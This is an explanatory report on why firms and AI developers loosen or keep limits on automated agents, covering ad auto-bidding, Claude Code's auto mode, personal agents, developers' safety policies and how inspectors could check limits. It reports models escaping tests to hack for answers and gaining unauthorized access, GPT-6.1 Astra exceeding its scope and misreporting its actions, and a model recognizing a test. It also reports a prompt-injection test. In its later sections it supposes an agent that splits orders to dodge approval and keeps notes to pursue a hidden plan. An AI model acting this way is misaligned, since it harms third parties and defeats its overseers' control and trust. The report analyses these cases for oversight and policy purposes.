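The example also shows that a looser limit can reduce profit. If the oven maker had set a target of 2, its software couldn't have bought the second search, and its profit would have been $100 instead of $1. If there had been many small searches instead of two, the software could have bought some of them, so the stricter target would have raised profit by less. A manager who looks only at sales would still prefer the looser target, because it brings in $101 instead of $100.

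### Whether an advertiser gains when its rivals automate

Automation can help all advertisers if it leads them to target different customers. Suppose two oven sellers advertise on a shopping site. Half the shoppers are worth $15 to the first seller and $5 to the second, and the reverse is true for the other half. If neither seller can tell the two groups apart, both bid $10 for every shopper, the winner pays $10, and neither makes a profit. If both use software that predicts what each shopper is worth, each seller wins the half it values more and pays $5 a shopper. The table gives a seller's average profit over all shoppers.

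| How the seller bids | Rival bids the same for everyone | Rival's software adjusts its bids |
|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | $0 | $5.00 |
| Software adjusts its bids | $2.50 | $5.00 |

The first seller to automate gains $2.50 a shopper, but its rival gains $5 because the software stops competing for the shoppers who suit the rival. In this simple case, a seller that keeps bidding manually doesn't fall behind. The platform's ad revenue drops from $10 a shopper to $5 once both sellers automate.

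Saremi and Subramanian (2025), in *Automated Targeted Bidding for Sponsored Ads on E-Commerce Platforms*, study a fuller version in which sellers also set their product prices. They find that automated bidding can lead sellers to raise these prices, because higher prices limit competition for ads. The platform may lose ad revenue even with many sellers, but its share of their sales can make up for the loss. Shoppers may therefore pay for part of the sellers' gains.

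*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that competing learning programs can settle on lower ad bids, which reduces sellers' costs. The platform can then recover some of the lost ad revenue by charging a higher commission.

Other results give advertisers a reason to loosen the limits they set for their software. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) considers two programs that learn from repeated auctions in which the winner pays the loser's bid. The losing program has little reason to bid high, so its bids spread over the whole range below what the ad is worth to its user. Winning is then often cheaper than it would be against a person who bid what the ad was worth to them, and a user can gain by telling its program that ads are worth more than they are. An advertiser that did this would weaken its own price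 limit to win more auctions. In theory, then, whether advertisers with tighter limits lose depends on the auction, what the software maximizes and how rivals' software learns.

### What Google and Meta took over

In automated campaigns, software makes most of the other decisions as well as setting bids. Google's Performance Max, which became widely available in late 2021, runs ads across Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and Google's other outlets. The advertiser supplies a budget, a goal, text and images, and Google's software decides nearly everything else. Meta's Advantage+ similarly automates choices about audience, placement and budget on Facebook and Instagram. The table, based mainly on PPC Land's *Google lets some PMax advertisers switch off search partners and display* (2026), shows how control over Performance Max changed.

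| Decision | At launch | Control kept or restored |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Advertiser | Budget cap, from the start |
| Bids | Software | Target cost per sale or target return, from the start |
| Which searches show the ad | Software | Controls on searches for the advertiser's own brand in 2023; blocked keywords for each campaign in 2025 |
| Where the ad appears | Software, across all outlets | One block list for the whole account in January 2026; opt-out from two networks, for selected advertisers, in mid-2026 |
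| Who sees the ad | Mostly software | Income exclusions, seen in one European account in July 2026 |

Performance Max had more than a million advertisers by 2025, according to AdExchanger's *Advertisers Finally Win Key Transparency Concessions From Google’s Performance Max*. Spending through Advantage+ reached a rate of $75 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI* (2026). That was roughly 32 percent of Meta's ad revenue, which totaled $59.4 billion for the quarter. The rate was up from the $60 billion that Meta announced in 2025, but Meta's total ad revenue also grew 27 percent in a year, so Advantage+ may not have gained much share.

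Figures for automated bidding alone are higher but older. Google says that more than 80 percent of its advertisers use it. Intempt, a marketing software company, traces that figure to Google's internal data from spring 2021.

Advertisers are also handing over creative work to AI. By April 2026, 8 million advertisers were using Meta's AI ad-making tools, according to PPC Land's *Meta Q1 2026 $56.3B revenue as AI tools double advertiser adoption* (2026). Meta's *2026: AI Drives Performance* (2026) put revenue connected with its video generation tools at a rate of $10 billion a year, and said the company was testing an assistant that remembers each advertiser's goals, which loosens a limit on memory. But the software's goals are still mostly sales, sign-ups or clicks that follow soon after an ad, so these products have widened the software's scope much more than they have lengthened its goal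 horizon.

Advertisers pressed Google for years to restore some of the controls they had lost. Before Google restored control over brand searches, retailers had spent millions of dollars bidding on their own trademarks, often to reach customers who were already looking for those retailers. Agencies also objected that Performance Max forced them to buy ads on outside websites that carry Google's search results. Industry research cited by PPC Land found that ads on those sites returned 37 percent less per dollar than ads on Google Search.

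Google had a commercial reason to add controls and reports. At the agency PMG, several clients moved money into Performance Max after testing it against an older type of campaign, and their spending on it rose by an average of 10 percent. PMG's head of search advertising credits the new controls and reports with raising spending. This is one agency's experience, and the clients may also have moved because the software had improved. Google also faced new competition from ads in ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in February 2026. In May, Microsoft announced more detailed reports for its own product, also called Performance Max, in *Providing more transparency for your Performance Max campaigns* (2026). So rivalry between platforms helped restore limits in this market.

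### Pressure from rivals and pressure from the platform

The economic objection assumes that a firm loosens its limits to keep up with rivals. Some advertisers probably did adopt automated campaigns for this reason. Microsoft says its version produces 8 percent more sales and other results that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and an advertiser who believed that would worry about rivals using it. But Microsoft sells the product, and the figure doesn't show that advertisers who refused it lost customers. Older campaign types are also still available, and one search manager quoted by PPC Land argued that Performance Max has little advantage over a combination of them.

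Competition among advertisers can't explain why Performance Max took away their choice of networks. An advertiser that wanted the software's bidding had to accept Google's choice of outlets too. Google has also moved some existing campaigns to a more automated product without waiting for advertisers to choose it. Google's *About reporting in AI Max for Search campaigns* says that from September 2026, search campaigns using certain older automated features will switch to AI Max automatically. A platform can loosen a limit for every advertiser at once, even if none of them would have loosened it to beat a rival.

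The platform's interest also differs from the advertiser's. Aggarwal and colleagues show that if budgets or targets are what stop advertisers' software from spending more, the platform earns the most those limits allow. With a target of 4, for example, the oven maker pays $3,000 for ads that bring in $12,000 of sales. If it lowers the target to 3 and its sales don't change, it pays $4,000. Rivalry can still lead an oven maker to lower its target, since doing so alone may win sales from its rival. But if both lower their targets and neither gains sales, the platform keeps the extra money.

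A dispute over Amazon's auctions shows why it matters who runs them. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 states sued Amazon over ads for products on its shopping site. Amazon had told advertisers for years that a winner would pay one cent more than the next-highest bid. The FTC alleges that from late 2018 Amazon added a price of its own, calculated to be close to the winning bid. AdExchanger's *The FTC’s Amazon Lawsuit Is Ad Tech’s History Of Opacity Repeating Itself* reports the FTC's allegation that 80 percent of winners were paying nearly their full bids by 2024. A firm that bid $20 against a rival's $10 would pay almost $20 instead of $10.01. If the allegations are true, honest bidding would have been as costly as it was at Overture, but advertisers wouldn't have known to lower their bids.

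Amazon denies inserting artificial bids and says it told advertisers they might pay up to their full bid. It also says that average winning bids fell 50 percent from 2019 to 2025, and that about 92 percent of ads go to someone other than the highest bidder because it favors relevant ads. Those figures don't show whether winners paid more than the advertised rule required. Advertisers can't easily check, because they would need to see the losing bids. They can limit what their agents bid but can't confirm that the auction is fair to them.

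### Whose money a limit protects

Most of the limits that survived automation, and most that advertisers won back, protect the advertiser's own money. Budgets and targets were there from the start. Controls on brand searches, blocked keywords and the choice of networks help advertisers avoid paying for ads that bring in little. Blocking unsuitable websites also protects the advertiser's reputation.

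Firms have a clear reason to stop loosening such limits at some point. If the oven maker keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales before advertising costs, an average return below 2.5 loses money. It may lower its target from 4 to 3 to match a rival, but going to 2 would hurt it whatever the rival did, unless it expected the new customers to come back. Budgets and returns are also easy to check. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) notes that advertisers can judge these systems by their results, without estimating what would have happened otherwise.

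Even spending limits can loosen a little. In July 2026 OpenAI changed the daily budgets for ChatGPT ads from fixed ceilings to seven-day averages, so an advertiser may spend more than the stated amount on a given day. The total budget stayed the same.

The advertiser's accounts contain no such stopping point for limits that protect other people. Aggarwal and colleagues report that once researchers count the burden ads place on the people who see them, the guarantee of half the best possible value disappears, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. A suitable minimum price for ads restores a guarantee, but the platform has to set it because no single advertiser can. Unless customers return the product or complain, the advertiser also has little financial reason to notice if software rewarded for sales makes its ads more misleading, as the models in *Moloch's Bargain* did.

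In Europe, stronger protection for users came from a regulator. Meta lets people in the European Union choose less personalized ads, and the European Commission pressed it to go further. Meta (2025) warned investors that more changes could significantly reduce its European revenue. Meta (2026) said it had agreed with the Commission on further changes and would begin introducing them that quarter. An advertiser or platform that made such a change alone would have given up well-targeted ads while its rivals kept them.

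Some restored controls may harm the public. The income exclusions in Performance Max let an advertiser hide its ads from the poorer half of households. This saves money for a seller of luxury ovens, but it could also keep useful offers from people who need them.

This evidence comes from a few large platforms, and outsiders can see limits that protect money more easily than limits that protect users. There are also exceptions. For example, Google and Meta have long banned tobacco ads, although tobacco companies would pay for them. But those bans apply to every advertiser on the platform, so no advertiser can gain on a rival there by dropping them.

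## What AI companies and their customers have done with limits since 2025

AI companies and their customers have loosened some limits on agents since 2025 and kept or tightened others. Pressure from rivals is only one possible reason for the loosening. Better models need less checking, users may want fewer interruptions, and automatic checks may have become cheap enough to replace human ones. Rivalry is the most likely cause when a firm loosens a limit soon after a competitor does, or names competition as its reason.

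| Date | What happened | Who set the limit | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them | Developer | May loosen |
| January 2026 | OpenClaw, a free agent with wide access to its user's computer, became popular | User | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic stopped promising to meet its strictest safety standards whatever its rivals did | Developer | Looser |
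| July and August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training after its models broke out of a test | Developer | Tighter |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's coding agent stopped asking for approval by default on several plans | Developer and user | Mostly looser |
| September 2026 | Business Standard reported that companies were restricting their agents' actions and access | Deployer | Tighter |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Developer | Tighter |
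| September to December 2026 | Meta and OpenAI brought personal agents to a wider public | Developer and user | Looser |

A developer's safeguards, such as the tests a model must pass before release, affect all of its customers at once, while a deployer's limits on scope and time horizon affect only its own agents. One kind can loosen while the other tightens, as happened in the summer of 2026.

### Coding agents that stopped asking

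The most detailed data on approval steps come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it originally asked the user to approve each action.

Many users changed the limits on their agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* summarizes a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. Among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them.

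Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted the agent more often. They had switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. A manager at an oven maker could likewise read a running list of orders and stop unusual ones, but only those the firm can still cancel.

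By the summer, most approval steps gave users little control over agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 percent of requests. About 62 percent of users had at some point switched off the checks or told the program to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

On August 14, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A separate AI check reviews each action and tries to block any that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for approval. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

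Auto mode removes a limit for users who had read every request, but adds one for users who had switched off all the checks. The payroll software company Gusto adopted it because engineers tired of the requests had begun to bypass the checks entirely.

### What the approval step was worth

To compare the automatic check with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked these commands 143 times, and the automatic check blocked the same commands 937 times.

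| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Requiring commands to pass both checks would have blocked 943, only 6 more than the automatic check alone, so the human step added almost no protection in this test. Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Branwen had warned that the pressure of work could reduce human control to a formality, and Anthropic measured this happening within hours.

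The testers were working in a practice environment, though, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs. Programmers may look more closely at commands that could delete their own work. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of single actions. An approval step can still be useful, then, if it comes rarely and covers a decision the person understands. An oven maker might do better to have its manager approve a month's purchasing plan than 200 separate orders.

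Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker because it covers only sessions that the company's safety system had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. If the system flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manually approved ones, auto mode would have had the higher rate of harm across all sessions.

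The automatic check also misses some dangerous commands, including 11 percent of those in the experiment. When the safety organization Apollo Research attacked it with invented examples, the check missed 12 percent at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Whether rivalry removed the approval step

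The order of events suggests that user demand drove the change, since users switched off approvals before Anthropic changed the default. Demand was strong because people had come to use the product so much. Anthropic found in a separate study that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, and at that rate even a brief request every few minutes becomes a serious nuisance. Cost also played a part because the automatic check uses extra computing. Anthropic stopped charging users on the affected plans for it a week before the change.

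Anthropic also faced competition. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, already had an automatic review mode and a "Full Access" mode by July, and a programmer who disliked Claude Code's requests could switch to it. Anthropic didn't give this as a reason for the new default, but it did compare the two products' security, using a test it had commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. The firm hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read while working, and tried each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 42 (5.83 percent) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's review mode.

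Auto mode can't explain much of that gap, because attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time even with all checks switched off. OpenAI had also updated its review mode by the time Anthropic published the results. But the comparison shows the two companies competing on the safety of their automatic checks, much as brokers competed on the speed of theirs once every broker had to have them.

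Anthropic also kept some limits in auto mode. The automatic check should never approve certain actions, such as sending a firm's code or passwords to outsiders. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own prohibitions. At first, Anthropic left auto mode optional for its Enterprise plan and for customers who reach Claude through cloud providers, to give their administrators time to review the change.

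### Personal agents with access to accounts

OpenClaw loosened more limits at once, allowing an agent more tools, run time and memory than a chatbot. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it under another name in November 2025, and it became very popular the following January. It runs on the user's computer, takes requests through messaging apps, keeps notes between tasks, and checks at regular intervals for something to do. A user who connects it to email and lets it read the web gives it all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

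Steinberger gave OpenClaw away and had no market share to defend, so competition between firms doesn't explain why it appeared. OpenClaw does show that many people wanted an agent with few limits and would install one despite the danger. It also weakens the idea that AI companies could keep such agents off the market by agreeing among themselves, because one programmer built this one on top of their models. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 to work on personal agents.

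The large companies followed within months. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents since mid-2026. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through a user's connected accounts without waiting for a request each time. OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive plans and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

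Meta's Muse agent has the best adoption figure. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of them let the agent spend money, how many connected their email or bank accounts, or how often they use it.

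The case that rivalry drove these releases is stronger than it is for coding agents. Six companies released similar products within about half a year, and an agent that can't read a user's email or place an order would lose customers to one that can, because access is much of what the companies are selling. But the timing has other explanations. All six companies had better models by 2026 than a year earlier, and all could see how popular OpenClaw was. They might have released these products even if each had been sure the others wouldn't.

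Colville worries about too little competition, because Google, Microsoft and Meta can connect an agent to products that people already use, including email, calendars and shopping, and one or two companies could come to dominate. Users who can easily change agents can leave a company that misuses their data or steers them toward advertisers. On this view, competition helps preserve limits that users value and can observe, even while it removes approval steps that annoy them. Users would find it harder to punish a company whose agent quietly favors advertisers, because they rarely see the offers it passed over.

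### What OpenAI's safety policy allows if a rival loosens

Two developers' safety policies allow for the possibility that rivals will be less careful. These policies cover catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, rather than a deployer's ordinary spending limits or approval requirements, but they are the clearest statements of how companies expect to respond to one another.

OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line in particular. Under the full policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system. It must also judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,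 acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that last claim.

Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a dangerous model at 5. The last condition lets OpenAI go down to just above 5. A third developer with the same clause could do the same, but neither could use the other's move to go below 5. If the rival later dropped to 2, both could go down to just above 2, so the least careful developer would set the lower limit for the others.

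The condition about overall risk might prevent this, depending on how OpenAI applies it. Suppose the rival's model has already raised the chance of a disaster by 2 percentage points, and OpenAI's adjustment would add another 0.1. OpenAI could reasonably call that increase small. But if ten developers each added 0.1 on the same reasoning, together they would add 1 percentage point.

The clause permits OpenAI to loosen its safeguards but doesn't show that it has. It could also affect scope limits, because the framework lists restricted permissions as a possible safeguard against a model that causes harm on its own. It has less to do with horizon limits, because OpenAI lists "long-range autonomy" as a subject it wants to research, not as a category that requires safeguards.

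### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That commitment didn't depend on what other developers did.

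The third version, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem." Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

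Anthropic kept some promises that depend on what its rivals do. Its promises to delay apply only to very advanced models, such as one that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
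| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards, the case where the economic objection applies most. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider a pause then, but doesn't promise one. The promise to match careful competitors follows the logic of the assurance game. As with the ten oven makers, its condition is harder to meet when there are more competitors, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about each one.

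Anthropic gave competition as a reason for the change, but it wasn't responding to a particular rival that had dropped a particular safeguard. A rival's conduct therefore caused the change only if expected conduct counts. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

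Anthropic (2026) also said it made the change because it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had passed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest standards alone. For example, the research organization RAND judged that its highest security level, meant to stop theft by leading spy agencies, wasn't currently possible. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the change, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky argued for the revision by saying that specific commitments had been a mistake in the first place. Mowshowitz describes the revision as abandoning many earlier commitments.

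Anthropic's record before the revision gives some support to the opposite view. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, including filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it reports that the cost was reasonable. It also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own in 2023. Companies can follow a rival that adopts limits as well as one that loosens them, at least when the limits are affordable.

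### Businesses that kept their agents on simple work

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken out of tests, and TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists the main cases. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test, reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August, Meta reported that a model had breached another company during a security test, and researchers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had left its test to look up answers.

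These models were taking tests for developers or researchers, not running a customer's purchasing or payroll. Businesses still have good reason to worry about an agent that will break into another company's computers to complete a task. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reported in September that companies were limiting what their agents could do and which systems they could reach, and setting rules for when a person had to step in. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI described a debate over whether to use several specialized agents instead of one "super agent" with full access. Using several specialized agents is close to what Hyland and colleagues propose.

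Most business agents were limited, according to a survey cited in the article. The Indian technology company Infosys and the research firm HfS asked 500 large companies about their use of agents. Almost 60 percent said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks. Only 16 percent had deployed agents across the whole company, and 12 percent were comfortable giving them broad access to sensitive data. Infosys and HfS had published these results earlier in the year, so the survey can't show that the summer's incidents caused the caution. Many firms had probably never loosened these limits.

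The firms mostly gave reasons that concerned their own losses. They cited poor governance, unclear accountability and weak security, and only 16 percent thought their security systems could readily handle threats specific to agents. Cost was another reason for restraint. Arun Ramchandran, who runs the engineering firm QBurst, thought most companies should use cheaper and less capable models for now. This fits Drexler's expectation that firms will avoid paying for abilities they don't need.

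Little in this evidence suggests that firms that limited their agents were losing customers. If most firms keep their agents on simple tasks, a cautious oven maker competes mainly with other cautious oven makers and, as Alchian argued, only has to do better than its actual rivals. The limits will be tested when a sizable minority of firms gives agents more freedom and does well. The survey can't be used to tell how close that is, because a firm may keep its most advanced agent on simple tasks by choice or because agents can't yet handle harder ones.

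### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

The summer's incidents also led OpenAI to tighten its limits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that after the company's models hacked Hugging Face, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and used the time to isolate its training systems better and expand monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer, restarting one on August 28. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns.

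A pause of this length sets a developer back only slightly. METR estimated in November that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a developer that stopped all progress for two weeks would end up about 8 percent behind on this measure, and OpenAI stopped only part of its work.

In September OpenAI went further and decided not to release a finished model. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, and OpenAI expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the scope it had been given and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model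 After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was willing to go beyond a request without checking back.

This was a developer's decision about a model, but it mattered for the limits deployers set. An oven maker can tell its agent to collect quotes and leave the ordering to a manager. If the agent has access to the ordering system and tends to exceed instructions, it may place orders anyway. If it also misreports what it did, the manager may not find out. The company could protect itself by withholding that access, but then it would lose much of what it was paying for.

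The decision is a counterexample to the claim that companies always put speed first, because OpenAI gave up a release even though it had rivals. But it doesn't show that a company will keep a limit that only protects others. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and hides it, so releasing the model could have cost OpenAI sales. Another incident so soon after July would also have hurt its reputation and invited regulation.

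OpenAI gave up less by skipping a model because it released new ones so often. It had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models in September alone, so customers already had something recent to buy. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. If fixing the problem had taken a year, the choice would have been much harder.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but objects that the company seems to have made the decision alone. A company that can shelve a model on its own can also release one that way. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and that its own pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position. OpenAI's *People must remain in control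 of the future* called for safety standards that all leading developers would share.

### Whether firms that give agents more freedom do better

The economic objection rests on the premise that agents with fewer limits earn more, so the most useful evidence would compare the profits of similar firms that give their agents different amounts of autonomy. There doesn't seem to be a published study that does this. The Infosys and HfS survey describes what firms allow, but not whether firms that allowed more did better.

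The nearest figure comes from Anthropic, which found that auto mode users among its team and enterprise customers completed about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). If auto mode caused the whole difference, a firm could do the same work with 20 percent fewer engineers. For a software company that spends a fifth of its revenue on engineers, that would save 4 percent of revenue and could raise its profit margin from 10 percent to 14, a noticeable advantage over a rival that kept its approval steps.

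But Anthropic didn't assign people to auto mode at random. Those who turned it on may have been heavier users with more suitable work, and might have completed more pull requests without it. A one-line correction also counts the same as a major new feature, and the count leaves out the work of reviewing the extra code and fixing mistakes. A firm could get a better answer by randomly assigning half its teams to auto mode for six months, giving both halves the same model and similar work, then comparing what each half earned and what its accidents cost.

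## Standards, laws and liability that could hold the limits

An outside rule can stop firms from loosening limits only if someone can check who is complying. Most of the limits on the oven maker's purchasing agent are fairly easy to check, because the agent acts through accounts and payment systems that keep records. A limit on how far ahead a trained model's goals extend is much harder to check.

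### Which limits an inspector can check

| Limit | What an inspector can check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | The accounts the agent can use, and a log of each use | Access it gets through another agent |
| Spending cap | The bank's record of payments | Promises to pay later |
| Approval steps | The name and time on each approval | Whether the manager read the order |
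| Run time | When each run started and stopped | One job spread over many runs |
| Memory | The files the agent keeps between tasks | Notes stored in other records |
| Goal horizon in the instructions | The text of the instructions | Longer-term goals from training |
| Goal horizon inside the trained model | Only indirect signs | Goals that don't show in tests |

The most reliable records come from systems that the agent can't edit. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, did worse than its predecessor at reporting its own actions, so an agent's own account is weak evidence. A bank can refuse any payment above the cap, which enforces the limit whether or not the agent cooperates. Hyland and colleagues suggest building systems that make each agent's scope easy to see. Agents would exchange information only in fixed formats, and the system would record every action and the source of each piece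 of information.

An inspector can check a random sample of records instead of reading them all. If 2 percent of large orders lack a manager's approval, a random sample of 100 has an 87 percent chance of including at least one of them. But sampling only detects violations of the rule as written. If orders above $2,000 need approval, an agent can split a $7,600 order into four of $1,900, and the inspector will find no violation. A weekly limit on total spending with each supplier would prevent this.

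An inspector can easily read a goal horizon written in an agent's instructions, but the model may have learned longer-term goals in training, and nobody can yet read those directly from its internal workings. An inspector can look for them by offering the agent choices. Suppose access to a supplier database saves $100 a month. An agent that cares only about this month should pay no more than $100 for it. If it would pay $600 but not $700, it is counting the savings about six months ahead. This test works on an agent that isn't hiding anything, but it is weak against one that recognizes the test, as Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2, and has a reason to appear short-sighted.

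The inspector could also examine how the developer trained the model, for example whether it set the discount factor to 0, as MONA does. That would be useful evidence that the model has a short time horizon, but not proof. The training records would look normal even if the model had acquired a long-term goal by accident and then scored well so that training wouldn't change it, as Christiano warned can happen.

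### How short tasks can add up to a long plan

Run time is easy to log, but an agent that keeps notes can comply with a run-time limit and still defeat its purpose. Suppose a law makes every purchasing agent stop after two hours, to keep agents from pursuing plans that last for months. The oven maker's agent might do the following:

1. In January, it orders hinges from a small supplier and notes that the supplier is short of work.
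2. In later tasks, it reads the note, sends the supplier more orders, and records how much the supplier has come to depend on the oven maker.
3. In June, its ninetieth task starts from a note that the supplier can't afford to lose the account. The agent demands a 15 percent discount.

The log lists 90 runs, each under two hours, that together carried out a five-month plan. The manager may be pleased until the supplier goes bankrupt.

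The limit was also supposed to make the agent safe to switch off. Stopping a run doesn't set the plan back, but only because the next run continues from the notes. The firm would have to delete the notes to end the plan, so an agent committed to the plan would have a reason to keep copies elsewhere.

A better rule would limit what an agent can carry from one task to the next. It could allow only specified kinds of facts, such as prices, delivery dates and defect rates, and require the firm to delete each fact 90 days after it was first recorded. If the 90 days ran from the last edit, the agent could keep its notes forever by rewriting them every week. The records of origin that Hyland and colleagues propose could be used to check when each fact was first recorded.

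This rule would make the agent less effective, because much of what helps in a negotiation doesn't fit into a list of prices and dates. Firms would be tempted to add a column for comments, and the agent could then store its plan there. A stricter rule could count all tasks that share notes as a single run, but the purchasing agent would then use up its two hours on the first day. Lawmakers would have to decide how much memory is worth the risk, and they have little evidence.

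### Standards from NIST and Singapore

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents on February 17, 2026. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes two related consultations, one on agent security and one on identifying agents and authorizing their actions. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the second project looks at how companies can define an agent's permissions and enforce them with existing standards for controlling access to computer systems. It may lead to a demonstration. NIST's work isn't binding, but Pillsbury notes that it often influences what regulators expect and what buyers require.

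Permission limits depend on an agent's identity. If a purchasing agent logs in with a manager's password, no one can tell from the log which of them approved an order. An agent with its own account can have fewer permissions than the manager, and the firm can cancel them without locking the manager out.

Singapore has gone further in telling firms to limit their agents. In January 2026, its government launched a framework for AI agents, which the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), described as the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for businesses. The first step is to choose suitable jobs for agents and limit their powers, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI* (2026). Firms should consider which systems an agent connects to,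 how sensitive the data is and how much autonomy the agent has. They should also set points at which a person must approve its actions, according to JD Supra's *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)*.

The framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as the law firm Bird & Bird points out in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework covers agents that a company buys as well as those it builds, so it would apply to an oven maker in Singapore that uses a vendor's purchasing agent.

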